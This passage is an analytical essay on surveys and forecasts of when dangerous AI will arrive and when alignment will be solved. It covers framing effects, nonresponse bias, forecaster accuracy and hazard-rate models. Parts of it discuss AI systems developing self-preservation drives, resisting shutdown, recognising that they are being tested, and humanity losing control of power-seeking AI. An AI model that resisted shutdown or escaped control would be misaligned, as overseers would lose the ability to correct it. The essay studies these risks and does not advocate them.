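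The summit's median is 17 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work. Part of the difference may be because the summit's question was about feasibility and didn't require a commercial product. Most of it probably comes from who attended, since people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to work on making it safe or travel to a summit about it. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, and an organiser accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk.

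Individual estimates of the risk within the group ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

We can't learn how common a belief is by surveying a group that formed around it. Its members may still be right, and may know things other experts don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested what AI experts know about safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The 111 respondents were mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference.

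A third of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. For *instrumental convergence*, the technical name for Russell's point that capable systems will tend to protect themselves and seek resources, the figure was 63%. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea, which cannot be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

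The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, thought people could always switch it off, and considered the catastrophic risks overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. When asked whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, academics averaged 2.93 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and safety researchers averaged 1.29. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom had been through the same fellowship programme.

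The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety ideas. Perhaps the ideas are convincing, or perhaps only people who are already worried read about them. The 2023 ESPAI suggests that familiarity alone doesn't raise risk estimates very much. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about them little. Even the higher figure is far below the safety leaders' 25%.

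Field's results also show that experts are hard to sort into the worried and the unworried. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A journalist could report that experts are worried or that many of them are not, depending on which statement the journalist cited.

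### Every task or every occupation

A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by wording that should not matter. The largest one in the ESPAI affects the dates. Besides asking when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, which is the HLMI question, AI Impacts asked when they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues report both forecasts for all three surveys:

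| Combined forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance for all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% chance for all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance for all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance for all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023, the date by which experts expected machines to be able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date they gave for every task. Yet occupations consist of tasks. An electrician's job, for example, includes planning a circuit, running cable and explaining the bill. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

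Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were computer and mathematical jobs, which are close to the respondents' own. Having a hard case in mind may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Some people may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

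The two versions differ much less on the year by which there is a 10% chance, and in 2023 the gap was 10 years. These surveys are therefore a little more reliable for judging how soon dangerous AI *might* arrive than for judging when it probably will.

Most readers have seen only the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for full automation. Six of them reported only the forecast for tasks, and one also reported the forecast for occupations. Adamczewski prefers to treat the two questions as versions of the same question and pool the answers, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. These dates also depend on using the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean, and Adamczewski has very little confidence in that choice.

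Pooling the groups' answers stops people from picking the date they like. It makes less sense if one group misread its question, because the result then lies between a good answer and a bad one.

### Giving years or giving probabilities

AI Impacts also split respondents at random between two formats. Half gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The others gave its probability within three fixed periods. The median answers, before any curve-fitting, were far apart:

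| Event | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Machines can do all occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For all tasks, people who gave years saw an even chance within 20 years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance over the same period at 30%. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, an even chance of HLMI was 17 years from 2023 (2040) for the people who gave years and 34 years (2057) for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two formats equally.

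Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts. In every ESPAI, the people who gave probabilities have forecast later dates. They may have taken the longest period offered as a hint about what counts as the distant future, and so hesitated to call HLMI nearly certain within it.

The trend is more trustworthy than the dates. Researchers expected a shorter wait after ChatGPT, whichever way AI Impacts asked. Even the question format that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

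### A narrower event with a higher probability

In 2023, AI Impacts put three versions of a question about extinction to separate random groups. All three covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
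| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. A government could also use an AI it controls to design a plague. Extinction through loss of control therefore cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high.

The medians exaggerate the effect, because so many respondents answer 5 or 10 that a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. But the means also differ by more than chance would easily explain, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern. Respondents may find a specific story easier to believe than a vague one. Some may also have thought they were supposed to assume that people could not control AI, which would justify a higher number.

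The time limit made surprisingly little difference. The median was 5% with and without it, and the mean was only slightly lower with it. Respondents may think that nearly all of the danger lies in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the period, in which case we can learn almost nothing about the risk per year from their answers.

The median rose from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but the medians for two wordings of the question in 2023 differed by at least as much. The rise is therefore meaningful only if both figures come from the same version of the question.

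### Percentages or odds

A much larger effect appeared in the survey of college graduates that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament. The 912 participants first answered in percentages, giving a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the institute showed participants examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and had them complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million. The AI estimate had shrunk by a factor of

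0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

or nearly six orders of magnitude.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so we don't know which one changed the answers. Readers of its announcement argued for each. One thought the long list of rare events had lowered the answers. Another pointed out that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low, while the same chance written as 1 in 1,000 sounds high.

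People disagree about how much this undermines the experts' estimates. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace doubts that ESPAI respondents who wrote 5% meant a tiny fraction of a percent, because someone who meant that would more naturally write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which can't all have meant "almost impossible". The effect has appeared only once, as far as Grace knows.

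An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among experts, who had mostly formed their views beforehand. The superforecasters were able to give very small percentages, since they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. But one sceptic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only a thousand, it would become about 1 in 30,000. Until somebody runs the experiment on experts, the extinction estimates are less reliable than their precision implies.

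### Who didn't answer

85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey, the ESPAI, did not take part. If researchers who weren't worried about AI were more likely to ignore the invitation, the results would overstate the field's concern.

Grace thinks this bias is small. AI Impacts kept risk out of the invitation, and it paid respondents $50 and sent repeated reminders to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, which means few people can have quit over the extinction questions. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but most of them probably left before the third page, where extinction first appears. A 15% response rate is also respectable for a survey sent to so many people, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got only 4%.

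Grace's best evidence that the headline figure did not come from people already worried about AI is the answers of respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of very advanced AI. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear of it, and their median probability of extinction or something similar was also 5%.

The team also compared a sample of respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. People in industry were 61% as likely to take part as researchers in general, those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave a median extinction risk of 10%, so respondents in a balanced sample might have been slightly more alarmed.

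None of this shows the opinions of people who skipped a survey for reasons nobody measured. AI Impacts asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey why they hadn't taken part, but only 12 answered. Two of them said they wanted to prevent harm that such research might cause.

A short calculation shows how much could depend on the missing 85%. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If x is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone contacted is

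0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × x

The median would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given an answer of at least 5%. That share is nine percentage points lower than the share among respondents, so the exact median is sensitive to who responded. The broader finding that concern is common in the field is much less sensitive, because it would hold even if only a third of the non-respondents were concerned.

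### A share of votes reported as a probability

Researchers can also misread their own survey questions. In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's November 2025 report presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

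A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist sees only a 10% chance of rapid progress. They expect 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 17% to choose it even if it doesn't, since people will disagree about what counts as rapid. The share they should predict is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 23%

The real probability could therefore have been less than half the published figure. It could also have been higher than the published figure, for a panelist who expected many colleagues to overlook rapid progress when it came.

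Two readers noticed the mistake, and by early December the institute had corrected the wording. The report now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. Some panelists had probably misread the question in the same way, as at least one superforecaster admitted doing, and the correction can't fix their answers. The institute had a sensible reason for the odd design. It can score the forecasts by counting votes in 2030, but nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was "rapid". The institute also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question.

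The readers also complained that even the slow scenario included AI that could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person about eight hours, and that panelists could not choose anything slower. The institute replied that "best match" covered slower futures too. It added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, so panelists disagreed about the present as well as the future.

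### How these effects compare with a gap of a few years

Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive three or five years before anyone can align it. Most of the effects on forecast dates are larger than that:

| Comparison | Dates or waiting times | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks or all occupations (ESPAI 2023) | 2047 or 2116 | 69 years |
| Giving years or giving probabilities (ESPAI 2023) | 17 or 34 years | 17 years |
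| Safety leaders or LEAP experts, with different definitions of AGI | 2033 or 2050 | 17 years |
| AI experts or superforecasters (2022 tournament) | 2046 or 2060 | 14 years |
| With or without assuming that AGI comes (LEAP experts) | 2050 or about 2057 | 7 years |
| Superforecasters or experts (LEAP 2026) | 2047 or 2050 | 3 years |

Errors of this size would matter less if they affected the capability date and the alignment date equally, because they would then disappear in the subtraction. Imagine researchers who, when they give years, expect dangerous AI in 17 years and alignment in 20. Suppose also that giving probabilities instead doubles any waiting time, as it did for HLMI:

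| Format for dangerous AI | Format for alignment | Dangerous AI | Alignment | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Years | 17 years | 20 years | 3 years |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 34 years | 40 years | 6 years |
| Probabilities | Years | 34 years | 20 years | −14 years |
| Years | Probabilities | 17 years | 40 years | 23 years |

When both questions use the same format, the researchers' answers put alignment after dangerous AI, although the gap is twice as long in one format as in the other. If the two questions use different formats, the same beliefs can put alignment well ahead of dangerous AI or a generation behind it. Taking the two dates from different surveys is even riskier, because the respondents and definitions change as well as the format.

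Asking directly about an interval avoids having to subtract one date from another, but the format of the question can still affect the answers. The ESPAI question about a speed-up after HLMI asked for probabilities, the format that has given later dates for HLMI. The answers imply a lag of roughly a decade, but if the format has the same effect there, the lag could be nearer to five years.

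## How accurate these forecasters have been so far

Some of these forecasts can now be checked. Most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exception is a group whose members already believed in rapid progress. Nearly all of this evidence is about what AI can do rather than whether people can align it.

### The tournament's first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

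Both groups did badly on AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
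| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters' on every question. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios to compare how well each group's forecasts fit the results:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The four questions weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised all the scores together. If the four amount to one question, the experts' advantage is only a factor of two to four.

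Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster change than the superforecasters in AI, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

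Participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that assumes the current trend will continue. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule.

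### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not give much lower estimates of extinction than everyone else, so this comparison gives no reason to believe the sceptics. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

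A real connection could still exist, because luck plays a large part in a score based on 38 questions. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as

0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15

which is easy to miss with fewer than two hundred people.

Accuracy on short-term questions may have little connection to accuracy about extinction. Someone can forecast a test score two years ahead by studying the trend, but the chance of extinction by 2100 depends on whether people can align or contain very powerful systems, and there is no trend to study for that. The superforecasters' misses are therefore a good reason to distrust their dates for advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust their low estimate of extinction risk, which rested mostly on what they thought would happen after such AI arrived.

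### Mathematics two decades early

The 2023 ESPAI asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks. According to Grace and colleagues, the two with the longest expected waits were in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 22 years, around 2045, and to solve long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, around 2050.

AI did both in about three years. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version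 of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that standard, the famous problems may already have been feasible in late 2025.

One early arrival doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, since 2050 was only the year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of solving famous math problems. But they also expected AI to wire a new house ten years before that, so they seem to have misjudged which tasks would be hard for AI. Developers can reward a model for every correct proof during training because computers can check proofs automatically. Much other work provides no such signal, so the miss in mathematics is a poor reason to make every other forecast two decades earlier.

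### Coding problems and longer tasks

More recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which LEAP panelists forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey.

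The jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked about METR's *time horizon*, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

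When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

From 2019 through 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, or about every seven months. If that continued from May, the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be

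3.1 × 2^(7.75/7) ≈ 6.7 hours

That is about twice the forecasts. With a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace, the horizon would be about 12 hours. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. At either doubling time, it would come by early 2027.

METR's exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

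People who follow the trend closely have also underestimated it. The post *i underestimated ai capabilities again* gives a forecast made in early 2026 of a 24-hour horizon at 50% reliability by the end of the year. At the time of the forecast, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. A month later, a new model had a horizon of about twelve.

### A group that expected rapid progress

The research group Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecasts were often good:

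| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

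The forecasters had some help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run forecasts were right.

The forecasters did worse on the questions closest to the capability date. These asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty is

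(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the worst miss was on weapons, where AI could help kill a great many people.

Some forecasts have overestimated the speed of AI progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of tasks AI can complete on tests with its success rates inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, AI could do real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than a hundred.

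Part of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of roughly three or four to explain. The 80% standard also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Low reliability at work is only modest reassurance about the capability date, because an employer may need a system that rarely fails, while a criminal using AI to break into a power grid can keep trying until it works.

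### Why alignment forecasts have no comparable record

Questions about capability are much easier to score than questions about alignment. A model either solves a programming problem or doesn't, and a computer can verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There is no agreed test for alignment, so forecasters have almost nothing to score.

The few exceptions provide little evidence. One is the earlier contest, whose forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and overestimated its safety. If that pattern held generally, dangerous AI would come sooner than forecast and aligned AI later, making the gap longer than people expect, but one test can't establish a pattern. The Metaculus question about OpenAI's announcement will add little evidence when it closes in 2027.

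The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030, but its AI questions don't cover alignment. By then analysts may know quite well how much to correct capability forecasts but still not know whether to move alignment forecasts earlier or later.

### Whether faster progress lengthens the gap

AI capabilities have come earlier than expected, but this makes the gap longer only if alignment's arrival moves up by fewer years than that of dangerous AI. If dangerous AI arrives eight years sooner than expected and alignment arrives ten years sooner, the gap shrinks by two years.

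Both dates could move because AI helps with research of every kind. Alignment researchers also write code, run experiments and read results. Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is 10 years away and alignment 16. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the speed of capability research:

| Speed of alignment research | Dangerous AI | Alignment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up for either kind of research | 10 years | 16 years | 6 years |
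| 2 times as fast | 5 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| 1.45 times as fast | 5 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| 1.2 times as fast | 5 years | 13.3 years | 8.3 years |

An equal speed-up halves the gap. Alignment research can speed up somewhat less than capability research without lengthening the gap, as long as its speed-up is at least 1.45 times in this example.

The speed-up in capability research also surprised forecasters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress at the company has roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the more precise estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that share very uncertain, and Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.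 thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment research, but OpenAI reports that its researchers spent 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. Growth sped up after a security incident in July. Having more people work on the problem should bring the alignment date forward even if AI doesn't help them.

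AI may help least with the parts of alignment research that most need it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, a routine part of safety work. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

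These results support the pessimistic bottom row of the table more than the second row. But they cover only current models, and a model that designs useless tests this year may design good ones next year. Alignment research also includes plenty of ordinary programming, which AI already speeds up. There is a strong case that both dates will move, but little reason to think they will move by the same amount.

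### What researchers can see inside AI systems

The 2023 ESPAI contains one forecast related to alignment that can soon be checked. Most respondents doubted that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, gives an early indication of whether they were right.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a cycle of hope and disappointment that mechanistic interpretability has already been through. Researchers first looked for single artificial neurons that stood for single ideas, such as "cat", and mostly failed. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. By 2025 that approach had run into problems too, because different teams got different maps of the same system, and a combination that seemed to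 mean "God" might respond to text unrelated to religion. When researchers used the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually worked at least as well.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, revived the original idea. He estimates that in one mid-sized language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. One famous neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars turned out to respond to V shapes. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls the work important but warns against treating it as a leap to 90% understanding, because earlier, much lower figures measured something different. Knowing what most neurons do is also far from knowing how they combined to produce a particular decision.

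A full solution would greatly help alignment by letting developers weaken the parts of a model responsible for deception and watch for dishonest reasoning while the model works. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes these possibilities but calls the field "very far from being solved".

Some researchers have stopped waiting for a full solution. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team now judges its work by whether it helps with safety problems in today's models. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's interpretability work on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

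With a little over a year until 2028, the sceptical majority looks likely to be right. Tools that help specialists with particular safety problems do not let an ordinary user learn why a system made a given choice. But Cammarata's findings came soon after the field's low point in 2025, and AI could speed up further progress.

This forecast will be harder to score than the one about the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose a model rejects a loan application in 2028, and its stated reason is that the applicant's income was too low. Even if that reason sounds right and matches the file, a judge could not confirm it without tools that trace the decision inside the model.

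## What the answers imply about the length of the gap in years

No major survey has asked how many years will separate dangerous AI from aligned AI, but several have asked for the chance of a catastrophe. A longer dangerous period should bring more risk, but calculating its length from the chance of a catastrophe also requires an estimate of how dangerous each year would be, which the surveys didn't collect either.

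### The same risk every year

The simplest model gives every year of the gap the same hazard rate, h. It is only an illustration, and no survey respondent had to reason this way. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the world has a 99% chance of getting through one year and about a 90% chance of getting through ten (0.99¹⁰). If the danger builds up continuously, the chance of a catastrophe during a gap of G years is

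P = 1 − exp(−hG)

Solving for the gap gives

G = −ln(1 − P) / h

These are the results for three median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable:

| Estimated risk | Gap at 0.1% a year | Gap at 1% a year | Gap at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (AI researchers, 2023) | 51 years | 5 years | 0.5 years |
| 3% (tournament AI experts) | 30 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |
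| 0.38% (tournament superforecasters) | 3.8 years | 0.4 years | 0.04 years |

The researchers' 5% estimate is equally consistent with a gap of six months and one of 50 years. Even the superforecasters' very low estimate is consistent with anything from two weeks to nearly four years. We can't work out the length of the gap from a risk estimate without knowing the hazard rate, which nobody has measured.

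Published assumptions about the yearly danger vary more than the columns of the table do. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive web page, spreads the tournament's figures evenly over 75 years. The experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000. For an existing dam, people tolerate 1 in 10,000 a year. Spreading the risk evenly is a reasonable way to compare AI with dams, but it treats AI as equally dangerous in every year from now on. If the experts' 3% all fell within three years, the risk in each of those years would be about 1%, or 25 times as high.

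At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has used the example of a 75% chance of losing control of AI over 18 months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) builds a model of AI development around this example. The implied hazard rate is −ln(0.25)/1.5, or about 0.92 per year, which means a 60% chance of catastrophe within any one year. At that rate, a 5% risk builds up in about three weeks.

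In the model, many different disagreements could also explain why the tournament's AI experts gave eight times the superforecasters' estimate. Both groups might have assumed a 1% hazard rate, with the experts expecting a gap of three years and the superforecasters one of less than five months. They might have agreed on three years but not on the hazard rate. Or the superforecasters might have seen only a one-in-eight chance of any gap. A combination is also possible, since halving each of the hazard rate, the length and the chance of a gap gives an eighth of the experts' estimate.

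### The chance that there is no gap

The formula so far assumes that dangerous AI will certainly arrive before anyone can align it. If the chance of that is q, the risk becomes

P = q × [1 − exp(−hG)]

and the gap is

G = −ln(1 − P/q) / h

For the researchers' 5%, this gives:

| Chance that there is a gap | Gap at 0.1% a year | Gap at 1% a year | Gap at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 years | 5 years | 0.5 years |
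| 50% | 105 years | 11 years | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 693 years | 69 years | 6.9 years |

Someone who is fairly confident that alignment will come first, but still puts the risk at 5%, must think a gap would be either very long or very dangerous. If q, the probability of a gap, is 5%, catastrophe has to be certain whenever there is a gap, and below 5% the equation has no solution.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the risk into six premises and reaches a total of about 5%, while the superforecasters' total was 1%. If we treat the first three premises together as the chance of a gap, that chance is 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters. A 1% chance of catastrophe in each year of the gap would then imply a gap of about 27 years for Carlsmith and 2.4 years for the superforecasters. Neither number is a real forecast, because the alignment premise concerns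 how hard alignment is rather than how long it takes, but the superforecasters were clearly more worried about alignment and less worried about the outcome.

The same pattern appeared when McCaslin and colleagues described a future in 2070 where spending on computing power is high, experts agree that alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to AI safety. The sceptical superforecasters gave this future a 38% chance, and five worried experts gave it 19%. The experts said it would make extinction about four times as likely, and the superforecasters said 1.3 times. The groups were tiny, but in both studies the people who gave lower risk estimates thought alignment trouble was more likely, so the two sides seem to disagree about how dangerous a gap would be or how long it would last.

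### A minimum that does follow

Risk estimates imply a minimum probability of a gap. When AI Impacts asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%. For that to happen, an AI must be powerful enough to cause extinction and must do something its developers did not intend. This is possible only in a period when dangerous AI exists without reliable alignment in use. An event can't be more likely than something it requires, so anyone who answers 10% must give such a period at least a 10% chance.

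Because of the words "in use", part of the 10% may cover cases where careless companies skip a reliable method after the alignment date. A respondent who assigns four percentage points to those cases needs to give only a 6% chance to a gap in the strict sense.

This minimum concerns whether there will be a dangerous period, and even a one-month period would satisfy it. To get a minimum length, we need a limit on how dangerous a year can be. If the respondent thinks no year could carry more than a 5% risk, each dangerous year adds at most five percentage points to the total, so they must expect at least two dangerous years on average, counting any future without such years as zero. If they think a year could carry a 50% risk, the minimum average falls to about ten weeks.

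The inference works only for loss of control, and many published risk figures also include other dangers. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports on a Lancet commission that counts AI among the threats that could cause extinction this century. The commission lists loss of control alongside deliberate misuses such as designing bioweapons or attacking hospitals and banks with ransomware. A terrorist would want an AI that does exactly what it is told, so someone could put the risk from AI at 10% and still be sure that alignment will arrive in time.

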